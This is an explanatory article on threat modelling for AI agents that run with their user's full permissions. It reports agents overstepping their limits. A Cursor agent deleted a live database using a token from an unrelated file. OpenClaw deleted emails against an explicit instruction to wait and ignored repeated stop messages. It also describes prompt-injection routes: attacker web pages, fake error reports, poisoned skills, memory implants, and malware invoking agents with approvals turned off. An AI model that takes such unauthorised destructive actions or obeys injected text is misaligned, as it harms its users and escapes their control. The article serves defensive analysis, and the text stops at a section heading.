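# Threat modelling for AI agents that act with the full permissions of their user

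## What does it mean for an AI agent to act with its user's full permissions?

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it choose and carry out actions, step by step, towards a goal set by a user. People use agents to write software, sort mail, build spreadsheets and answer chat messages. Many agents run on the user's computer, under the user's account and logins. Such an agent has *full user permissions*, which means it can read, change, send and delete whatever the user can, and access checks do not distinguish its actions from the user's.

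There is a decent case that giving an agent full use of one's account is like running an untested program. People have always run programs under their own accounts, few ever inspected them, and the usual precautions (backups, updates, some care about where software comes from) kept the damage tolerable. There is also a case that an agent is different, because text it reads while working can change what it does next, which is not true of a calculator or, mostly, of a word processor. Both cases depend on how the agent is built and what the account gives access to.

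### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, a program that passes it text, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. Each action goes through a *tool*, which is any function the agent can call, such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a browser, a file editor or a mail service.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. Here it requests the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the printed text to the prompt and queries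 the model again. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model replies with a message for the user instead of a tool request.

The model never touches the disk. It outputs a string, and an ordinary program acts on it. The program returns another string, which joins the user's request in the same prompt. Codex labels each message with a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with the system's instructions above the user's. But the label is one more input to the model, which may not give it the intended weight. The AI company Perplexity, which operates agents itself, submitted a paper to the US standards agency NIST, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, in which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that models "cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data". In the survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues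 (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and put it first among six architectural weaknesses from which they derive the threats to agents.

### What the operating system checks

When the harness runs `cat README.md`, the operating system starts a new process under the same user account as the harness. The kernel (the core of the operating system) lets the process read the file if that account has permission to read it. If the command instead names the private key that the user keeps for logging in to servers, the kernel makes the same check and allows the read. It does not check whether a person typed the command or a model proposed it.

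The harness has that information, so it usually handles approval prompts for an agent's actions. The other place for a control is a *sandbox*, an enclosure such as a virtual machine or a restricted process that limits what the code inside can reach. Codex has one, but Bolin explains that it applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from elsewhere, such as those a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for attaching outside services to agents), have to enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore have a sandboxed shell and also a mail tool with full access to the inbox.

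A user can give the agent a separate account so that the operating system can distinguish the agent from the user. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), the Singapore media and technology regulator's guide to one popular agent, recommends something similar: creating accounts, tokens and datasets solely for the agent and keeping personal credentials out of it. Sharing the user's account is therefore a choice, but a convenient one, because an agent with an empty account can do very little until somebody grants it access to the things it is supposed to work on.

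### What comes with the account

An agent with its user's full permissions can normally open every document the user has saved and every configuration file. Much of the agent's other access comes through those configuration files.

Developers keep keys on their computers. Some are cryptographic keys for logging in to servers, and others are API keys, long random strings that let a program use an online service at the key owner's expense. Developers also keep access tokens, which a service issues after a login so that a program doesn't need to store the password. A service generally treats whoever presents the token as the user, within the token's scope. Browser sessions work in a similar way. After a person logs in to a website, the browser keeps a cookie, a small file that stands for the completed login. An agent that operates the user's browser can therefore use sites where the user is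 already logged in without entering the password or the code from the user's phone.

These credentials let the agent act beyond the laptop, on the company's code server, in the user's mail account and perhaps at the bank. IMDA points out that an attacker who compromises an agent inherits every credential the agent uses on its owner's behalf.

Full user permissions are more limited than an administrator's. An ordinary account generally cannot replace parts of the operating system or open other people's files. These limits offer little protection on a single-user laptop, where nearly everything the owner would mind losing belongs to the owner's account. Apple's macOS also asks the user before a program first opens folders such as Documents. But the permission applies to the application in which the agent runs, often a terminal, so approving it once covers whatever commands run inside that application.

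### Desktops, phones and web pages

An agent has its user's full permissions because desktop systems such as Windows, macOS and Linux usually run a program with all the authority of the person who starts it. Li and colleagues trace this to an assumption that danger comes from malicious data, typically from the internet, rather than from the programs themselves. Desktop systems therefore trust programs and defend them against that data.

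Phones, unlike desktop computers, don't assume that programs can be trusted with all of the user's files. Android and iOS have to run apps from unknown developers, so each app runs in a sandbox. It cannot open another app's files, and it has to ask before it uses the camera, contacts or location. Web pages are restricted even further. A page's script cannot freely browse the disk, and the same-origin policy stops a script from one website from reading another's data. A malicious flashlight app or recipe site therefore cannot read the user's tax returns, which a desktop program could simply open.

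Agents also blur these distinctions in the browser. The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user, who can read an account number on one site and type it into another. Browser makers relied on the user to judge whether doing so was wise. When an agent operates the browser, it does this reading and typing instead of the user.

Li and colleagues list the assumptions that made it tolerable to give people broad authority: most users mean well, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the rest, and people act slowly. An agent can't be deterred by the threat of losing a job, and it works at machine speed. Speed is the less important difference, because scripts and computer viruses have run at machine speed under users' accounts for decades, but they never had a person's discretion. A script deletes the files its author listed, while an agent told to tidy a folder decides which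 files are clutter.

### The agents people run

Two kinds of agent supply most of the real cases: personal assistants, with OpenClaw the best known, and coding agents.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own device and takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025. A component called the gateway keeps the chat connections open and routes messages to the agent, which retains memory between sessions. Users extend OpenClaw with *skills*, installable packages of instructions, often with code, for specific tasks. Many skills come from a public marketplace called ClawHub. IMDA reports that unless the owner turns on sandboxing, OpenClaw has the privileges of the account that installed it and can open any file that account can, including the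 keys, tokens and session data that OpenClaw itself stores.

In the default set-up for a single trusted owner, OpenClaw also runs commands on the computer without asking for approval, which its *Security trust model* describes as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). The developers have reasons for this. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, which draws on interviews with the team, reports that users complained about tighter limits on the agent's workspace, while looser limits exposed the project to security incidents. By 26 August 2026 the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks on GitHub, which hosts its code. A star is roughly a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so these numbers measure interest, and the number of people who actually run OpenClaw could be very different.

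There are better figures for coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Code as a command-line tool in February 2025, OpenAI's Codex followed soon after, and both companies released desktop apps in 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users for Codex alone, about a fifth of them office workers rather than developers. By late September, OpenAI was reporting over 35 million weekly users for Codex and its sister product ChatGPT Work combined, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A machine-written summary accompanying 机器之心's mid-October article *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) gives a figure of more than 40 million, which is less reliable than the September one. The June and autumn figures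 cover different products, so not all of the increase is growth in Codex.

These totals also don't measure how many people run an agent with full access, since Codex can run in the cloud or with its sandbox on. Data on how people use Codex are more relevant to security. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex usage data by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who were OpenAI staff and paid outside academics, found that 26.6% of users used skills and that more than 10% managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A user with three agents working on tasks of that size is not reading every command they run.

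### An example laptop

Take the work laptop of a software developer, with one agent on it that has full user permissions. The developer uses it to fix code, look things up and answer colleagues. Here is what it can reach:

| Untrusted sources it reads | Private stores it can open | Outward channels it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Documents | Web requests |
| Downloaded repositories | Keys and tokens | Code pushes |
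| Chat messages | Browser sessions | Chat replies |
| | Company source code | |

A repository is a project folder with its history, and developers routinely download repositories from strangers. A code push sends changes from the laptop to a shared server. Web requests count as an outward channel because the address an agent requests can contain data. If the agent requests a page at an attacker's site and the address ends in the text of a private key, the attacker gets the key, whatever the page shows.

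Each combination of an untrusted source, a private store and an outward channel is a *leak path*, a route someone could use to steal data. For example, one leak path runs from a web page to the user's keys and tokens and out through a web request.

### The vocabulary of threat modelling

A *threat model* is a structured account of what needs protecting, who or what could harm it, how they could do so, and what the account assumes. A very small one for the laptop might cover protecting the company's source code from strangers who can put text in front of the agent through the web, repositories or chat, assuming that the makers of the AI model and the harness are honest. That assumption matters as much as the other parts, because if it is false, the threat model is no help in predicting what happens next.

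Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and wrote a standard textbook on it, reduces the work to four questions. They ask what the system is, what could go wrong with it, how to respond, and how good the resulting analysis is. The table above begins to answer the first question for the laptop. OpenClaw's developers briefly answer the third in their documentation. They advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to rely on the model last, assuming that someone can manipulate it. They add that most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

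The *attack surface* of a system is all the places where an adversary can put something in, take something out or cause an effect. Li and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the inputs and channels that an adversary can control. The wider definition is safer for an agent, because harm can occur through an outgoing chat reply even though no adversary controls it directly. On the laptop, the chat connection is part of the attack surface as both a way in and a way out.

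A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where data or requests should be checked before crossing, because the two sides are trusted differently. For example, there is a trust boundary between a stranger's chat message and the agent's shell. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, around either a single owner or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent inside that boundary shares the agent's authority over its tools. Many people have connected OpenClaw to a busy Slack channel without considering that everyone in the channel could then access their files through the agent.

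*Least privilege* is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. An agent that summarises one report needs to read one file, but on the example laptop it can read them all. The rule works well for a program with a fixed job but is harder to apply to an agent, because the user states a goal and the model works out the steps, so nobody knows in advance which permissions the task will need. Where the rule fails, the main concern is the *blast radius*, which is everything that could be damaged if a component were taken over or went wrong. The blast radius of the laptop's agent includes all four private stores and whatever the logins inside them give access to.

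*Prompt injection* is text written by someone other than the user that the model treats as an instruction. It is *direct* when, for example, a stranger in a shared channel tells the agent to post a file and the agent obeys. It is *indirect* when the text is in content the agent reads. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an indirect case in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them.

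The sender of that email has no access to the inbox, but the agent does and uses it for the sender's benefit. This makes the agent a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write in a protected system folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Every access check passed because the compiler itself was allowed to write there, and nothing in its design kept track of whose authority applied to which file.

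### Untested code and untrusted code

The opening comparison of an agent to an untested program tends to merge two different worries. *Untested code* has not had its behaviour checked and may do harm by mistake. *Untrusted code* may have been written or altered by an adversary. A script that a colleague wrote in a hurry is untested, even though nobody suspects the colleague. An installer from a pirate site is untrusted, although it may work perfectly.

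Mistakes and adversaries call for different precautions. Testing helps a lot against mistakes, because serious bugs tend to show up eventually in ordinary use. It helps much less against an adversary, who can write code that behaves well until the test is over. Similarly, backups can restore accidentally deleted files, but they don't help when someone steals a key.

OpenClaw has had both accidental flaws and deliberately malicious skills. It grew out of a hobby project and reached the public without extensive security testing. By late April 2026, IMDA notes, a public database listed over 400 known vulnerabilities in connection with it, more than 100 of them in the second-highest severity class and more than 10 in the highest. Some did not involve the AI model. Li and colleagues cite one that let an attacker run code on the owner's machine after a single click. On ClawHub, the security firm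 Koi found 341 malicious skills on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. IMDA also relays a report from another firm, Trend Micro, of a program that steals data from Apple computers and was disguised as skills for downloading videos or tracking cryptocurrency.

The model itself is harder to classify. Its makers presumably don't mean the user harm, so it resembles untested code, and it will stay partly untested because nobody can test it on every text it might read. But Li and colleagues argue that text acts as code in these systems, because it influences which tools the model calls and in what order. If they are right, even an agent from an honest company, with every known bug fixed, runs untrusted code whenever it reads a stranger's web page.

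## How can an outsider use the permissions an agent holds?

An outsider can take files from the example laptop by getting text in front of the model that leads it to request two actions in a row, opening the files and then sending them out. The agent can already do both, so the outsider does not need a password or a flaw in the operating system.

### One attack, check by check

Suppose the developer's code fails to build, and they ask the agent to find out why. The agent searches for the error message and opens a page that an attacker wrote for people with that problem. Most of the page is ordinary advice, but in one paragraph the attacker describes a "diagnostic step" that involves collecting some settings from the computer and sending them to a support address. Those settings include the access token for the company's code server.

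| What happens | Which check applies | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the page | The operating system checks that the account may use the network | The developer browses from the same account |
| The harness adds the page's text to the prompt | None | The agent has to read what it fetched |
| The model requests the settings file | The harness checks that the tool exists and the request is well formed; the operating system checks that the account may read the file | The developer owns the file |
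| The model requests a web address that contains the token | The same checks, for the network | Web addresses often contain long strings |
| The attacker logs in with the token | The code server checks that the token is valid | It is valid |

Each check covers a single step, but the theft combines two steps, reading a secret and then contacting a stranger. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check on the combination, called data isolation. For each piece of data in an outgoing request, the system works out where the data came from and whether data from that source may go to that destination. A token on its way to an attacker's server would fail this check, but only if somebody had written down which flows are allowed, and nobody has done that for a personal laptop. Deriving the list from the developer's own permissions wouldn't help,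 because nothing on the laptop stops developers from sending their tokens wherever they like.

The harness could also check more than it usually does. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, by Mellafe Zuvic (2026), who audited three toolkits for building agents, distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether a particular call, with particular values, should go ahead. The toolkits were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. By default, all three limited the available tools, but none checked the values in each call against a fixed policy and blocked calls the policy didn't allow.

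In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account because the account number was a well-formed string. A separate program with a list of approved accounts refused the same request. This approach suits payments because the list of correct accounts is short. Listing every shell command that a coding agent might legitimately run would be much harder.

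### From Hardy's compiler to a formal condition

The compiler that overwrote the billing file in Norm Hardy's 1988 article had permissions from two sources. It could write to the user's files because the user had started it, and to the protected system folder because it kept usage statistics there. When the user named an output file, the compiler could not specify which permissions to use, so the operating system allowed the write if either set covered that file.

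Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that identify a file and grant the right to use it. To choose an output file, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for it, and the user would not have had one for the billing file.

Siu and colleagues express the confused deputy as a condition on permissions. Let R be the set of permissions in a system, so that (a, t) ∈ R means that a may access the target t. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses t at the request of a logged-in user and

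(user, t) ∉ R and (agent, t) ∈ R.

For example, an employee might ask a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, so it answers. Two other cases have the same form. In Hardy's, the compiler is the agent and the billing file is the target. In the other, a colleague in a Slack channel asks somebody else's OpenClaw for a private file.

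The stolen token does not meet this condition, which requires a target that the agent may access and the user may not. An agent with its user's full permissions may access exactly the same targets as the user, so it can never be a confused deputy towards that user in this sense, even if it posts every key on the laptop to a public website.

Hardy's remedy, capabilities, is much less effective here for the same reason. The developer has rights to everything in the account, so capabilities would help only if the developer gave the agent just a few of them for each task, which is another way of applying least privilege.

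### Whose instruction is the agent following?

Other researchers define a confused deputy more broadly. Their definitions don't require the user to lack a permission, so they cover the stolen token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, call it a confused-deputy failure when a malicious skill's author influences how an agent uses its legitimate authority. They cite Hardy and add that the attacker needs no extra privileges because the agent's existing ones are enough. Mellafe Zuvic applies the term to any privileged component that an attacker's input causes to misuse its authority.

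Changing who counts as the requester reconciles the narrow definition with the wide one. Let w be whoever wrote the instruction that the agent is following. The condition becomes

(w, t) ∉ R and (agent, t) ∈ R.

The condition still cannot hold when w is the developer, but it does hold when w is the author of the web page, who has no right to the token. R is the same in both cases, so a list of permissions cannot distinguish them, and the system has to find out who w is.

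Siu and colleagues have a separate test for this, called source authorization. One function identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action, and another traces those inputs to their sources. An indirect prompt injection occurs when at least one source is unauthenticated (such as a web page, rather than the logged-in user) and the action does not serve the user's task. They include the second condition because people often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. If a user asks for help with a recipe from a website, "bake at 350°F" comes from an outsider, but following it serves the user's task.

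Neither function exists in a reliable form. Siu and colleagues present them as ideals that real defences approximate, because a neural network keeps no record of which sentence caused which action.

The allowance for useful instructions is also hard to get right. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe site contains text naming a particular payment card, and a shopping agent uses that card. They call this a violation even though paying serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. But the source condition in their final formula accepts an outsider's instruction whenever the action serves the task, so it would accept this purchase. Attackers can use the same gap by making a harmful action look like part of the task. An ideal judge would recognise that sending away a token does not help diagnose a failed build, but the actual judge may be another language model,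 which the attacker can also try to manipulate.

Some attacks contain no harmful instruction. As the security researcher Johann Rehberger puts it, "An attack does not tell the model what to do." In August 2026, he compromised Claude Code with a website and an ordinary user request to summarise a page, which was the only instruction involved. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) explains that Rehberger set up the site so that a series of reasonable-looking choices by the agent ended with it running the attacker's code.

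Wang and colleagues use a rule based on influence rather than instructions. Text from a skill may reach a sensitive operation only if the harness has validated it for that operation, the user has consented to that kind of use, or the harness has access to a record of the text's origin when it decides. If the rule were extended from skills to web pages, it would probably cover Rehberger's attack. It would also flag a lot of ordinary work, since nearly everything an agent does depends on something it has read. That would be a serious problem in a running system but a small one in a threat model, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss.

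### Content the agent reads during a task

The attack on the build error uses the simplest route, which is to put text where the agent will look. That text can be in an error report as well as on a web page. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites submit their reports with a key that is public by design, so anyone can submit a fake report. Tenet's researchers wrote fake reports containing a command formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with open errors, the agent fetched the fake report and ran the command with the developer's privileges.

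Tenet calls this "Agentjacking". In what it describes as controlled testing, it saw more than 100 agents act on planted errors. It also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, which were potential targets rather than victims.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* cites Tenet's figure of an 85% success rate across the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Without the number of trials or a breakdown by agent, that figure shows little more than that the attack usually worked. The agents reportedly ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and only added a filter for one specific string. A filter probably can't do much more, because an attacker can word the same command in countless ways.

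In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published "Friendly Fire", an attack on agents that check open-source code for security problems, a use that AI companies advertise. The researchers took a copy of geopy, a real library for looking up geographic locations, and added files that presented a malicious program as part of the project's normal security checks. When they told the agent to test the folder for security problems, it ran the program without asking the user.

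The attack worked on Claude Code with three of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both products were in modes where an AI classifier approves commands it classifies as safe and refers the rest to a person or blocks them. The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and did not need to change it for the other models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program.

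This is a proof of concept, and the AI Now Institute gives no success rate, saying only that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success". The demonstration ends once the attacker's code runs, so it does not cover escaping a sandbox or moving to other machines. A real attacker would also have to get the altered library onto the victim's computer. The institute contacted both companies, although their disclosure policies exclude this kind of attack, and reports no reply from either. The failure of four models does not establish the institute's conclusion that nobody can fix such flaws at the level of the model, because a future model might resist the attack.

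Cruder attacks are less effective. The AI Now Institute mentions that the maintainer of jqwik, a software testing tool, added a line prompting AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the line and stopped, but other agents did not.

### Skills and tools the user installs

A web page can usually influence an agent only once, during a single task, but a skill stays on the computer, and the harness presents its text to the model as instructions for doing the work.

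Microsoft's security researchers described this route in five steps in a February 2026 article on running OpenClaw safely. An attacker publishes a poisoned skill on a marketplace such as ClawHub. A user or the agent installs it. The skill gives the attacker access to the agent's stored state, including its tokens and settings. The attacker then uses the tokens through the ordinary interfaces of online services, where the activity looks like normal automation. Finally, the attacker changes configuration to keep the access, for instance by adding a scheduled task or granting a new permission to an outside app, so deleting the skill at that point does not end the attack.

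Wang and colleagues measured how easily a skill's text can reach sensitive operations. They searched the source code of 11 open-source agents and found 1,566 possible paths from a skill to operations such as running a command or opening a file. Then they generated test skills that contained unique marker strings, ran them, and looked for the markers in what the agent executed. They confirmed 104 vulnerabilities, counting only cases with an observable harmful effect.

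When they gave the agents the same text as a direct prompt instead of a skill, only 33 of the 104 still worked. This is surprising if one expects agents to give the most weight to the user's own words. The harness partly explains it. OpenClaw's standing instructions list the installed skills and direct the model to read and follow the relevant one. OpenClaw also has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, so they run without the user's approval.

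Ordinary skills use the same paths. In 2,963 tests with 633 skills from public marketplaces, about a quarter of the runs used one of them. Most of those skills presumably do what their developers promise, but Wang and colleagues turned 15 of them into complete attacks with only small edits.

Tool descriptions carry a similar risk. The harness puts them in the prompt so that the model knows when to call each tool, and whoever writes a description can include instructions in it.

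### Memory that acts in a later session

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences and summaries of past work, and the harness adds these notes to later prompts. If an attacker's page leads the agent to save a false note, the note can change what the agent does days later, when the page is gone and the developer has asked for something unrelated.

This makes it harder to work out whose instruction the agent is following. On Thursday, the note appears to come from the agent itself. It can be traced to the attacker only if the harness recorded on Monday that the note was based on a stranger's page. Siu and colleagues point out that current benchmarks typically reset the agent between tasks, so they cannot detect failures that carry over from one session to another.

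*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates the implant, which is the hidden change, from the trigger that activates it. The system behaves normally until a condition involving the current conversation, surroundings, memory and harness is met. This could be a date, a combination of ordinary words or the presence of a particular tool. Testers can't try every combination of conditions, and testing the model in a chat window reveals little about how the same model behaves with a different memory and different tools.

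The separation also matters for cleanup, because deleting the email that triggered an attack doesn't undo the change to the agent's memory, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious skill. Researchers have demonstrated the individual parts of such attacks, often with high success rates. But in evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public report of the complete scenario, in which dormant implants in many agents activate together and cause widespread destruction.

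### Malicious software that calls the agent

An attacker who already has code running on a machine can use the agents installed there, as the Nx compromise showed. Nx is a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions that ran a malicious script on installation. The script looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and instructed it to search the disk for files likely to contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded stolen data to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

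The script already ran under the victim's account, so it could have opened the same files without the agent. Because the script and the agent had nearly the same permissions, the agent was hardly a confused deputy, even in the wider sense. The agent mainly saved the attackers from writing their own search program, which security software might have recognised. An agent could give malware more access in some cases, for example on a Mac where the user has granted folder access to the terminal but not to other programs.

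Defences against prompt injection do little here. The request reaches the agent through its normal input, from a process running under the user's account, so the harness treats it as a request from the user.

The routes therefore differ in what the outsider has to do beforehand and in how the harness presents the attacker's text to the model:

| Route | What the outsider needs first | How the text appears to the model | What it takes to clean up |
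|---|---|---|---|
| Content read during a task | A page, message or report that the agent will open | As the result of a tool call | Ending the session, if the agent saved and ran nothing |
| Installed skill or tool | Someone to install it | As directions for the task | Removing it and undoing its changes |
| Altered memory | An earlier success by another route | As the agent's own notes | Finding and deleting the false note |
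| Malware that calls the agent | Code already running on the machine | As the user's request | Removing the malware and replacing stolen keys |

### How often do injections succeed?

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

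If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's cumulative success rate would exceed 78.6% after eight attempts. The actual rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard, so repeating an attack helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

Digital Applied (2026) summarises newer coding results from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero in an earlier test, so the later test was probably harder, and figures from different cards are not directly comparable. The 0.41% is very low if it is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts, but if it is the chance per attempt, 200 independent attempts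 would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

Anthropic adds that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A review of the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further improvement against indirect injection. It also notes that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify, a relative weakness that an attacker could exploit by posing as the user.

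A low average success rate in testing doesn't rule out an attack that usually works. According to Heaton, an outside firm testing for Anthropic tried 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most approval prompts, and no attack succeeded. Rehberger's website then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of runs. Auto mode had been the default since mid-August. Even if the 72 scenarios are treated as a random sample, zero successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. Real attackers also look for the one scenario that works and reuse it, rather than choosing at random.

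Mellafe Zuvic reports how often 27 models from several companies tried to take an unauthorized action in a sandbox. The average was 60.3% per trial for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, with wide variation in both groups. A crude injected command worked on GLM-4.7 in 28.3% of trials, while a version that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task worked in every trial. The same change in wording raised the rate for Mistral Large from 2.7% to 45.9%.

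Newer models still do not resist every attack. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor that uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers. One of these models is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has broken.

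## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can delete its user's data while working on the user's request, on a computer that no outsider has touched. Sometimes the agent understands the task but has the wrong facts, so it deletes the wrong folder, relies on an out-of-date file or repeats an action that should happen once. Sometimes it misreads the request. It may also understand the request but go further than the user would allow in order to finish the job. Real incidents tend to mix these causes.

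### An error: the course database

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent could run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems, on the same set-up that managed the course platform (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*).

Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, called a state file, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes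 everything the state file lists. The old file listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of student work, along with the automatic backups.

AWS support found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. He blames himself. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two projects separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. Before the agent finished, he also read its reason for using the destroy command and found it logical, because he shared its assumption that only the duplicates would be deleted. He later told Fortune that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

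In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes this to a Windows directory junction, a folder that is a link to another folder. The instruction was clear, but the agent misjudged which files were part of the test copy.

### A lost instruction: the inbox

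In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted and archived hundreds of emails anyway. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut it down.

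Yue's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, is that the inbox was too big. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait, so the model continued without it. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which presumably never triggered compaction.

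Compaction does not explain why the agent also ignored her messages to stop, since she sent those after the deletions had begun. It is also unclear how much she lost permanently. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent as saying it "bulk-trashed and archived" emails, which suggests that she could have recovered many of them from the trash folder. The article does not report whether she did.

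### Beyond the task: PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. According to Crane (2026), in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. The volume held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

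Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token covered the whole account, and adds that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make the choice obvious. Railway's system accepted the deletion just as it would have from a person or a script. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but there was no such delay when a program called Railway directly. Railway has since added one.

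PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full.

When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which would make the case partly a plain error. But nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the guess would not have justified using a token from an unrelated file. The agent also said it had broken a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a tool for tracking changes to code). Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover what it did.

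These confessions are poor evidence because a model explaining its earlier behaviour generates text from the conversation and has no reliable record of what caused the action. When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, the agent said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This contradicts her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction, but her question had just restated it, so the agent could have given the same answer without having retained it.

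### What decides whether the data comes back

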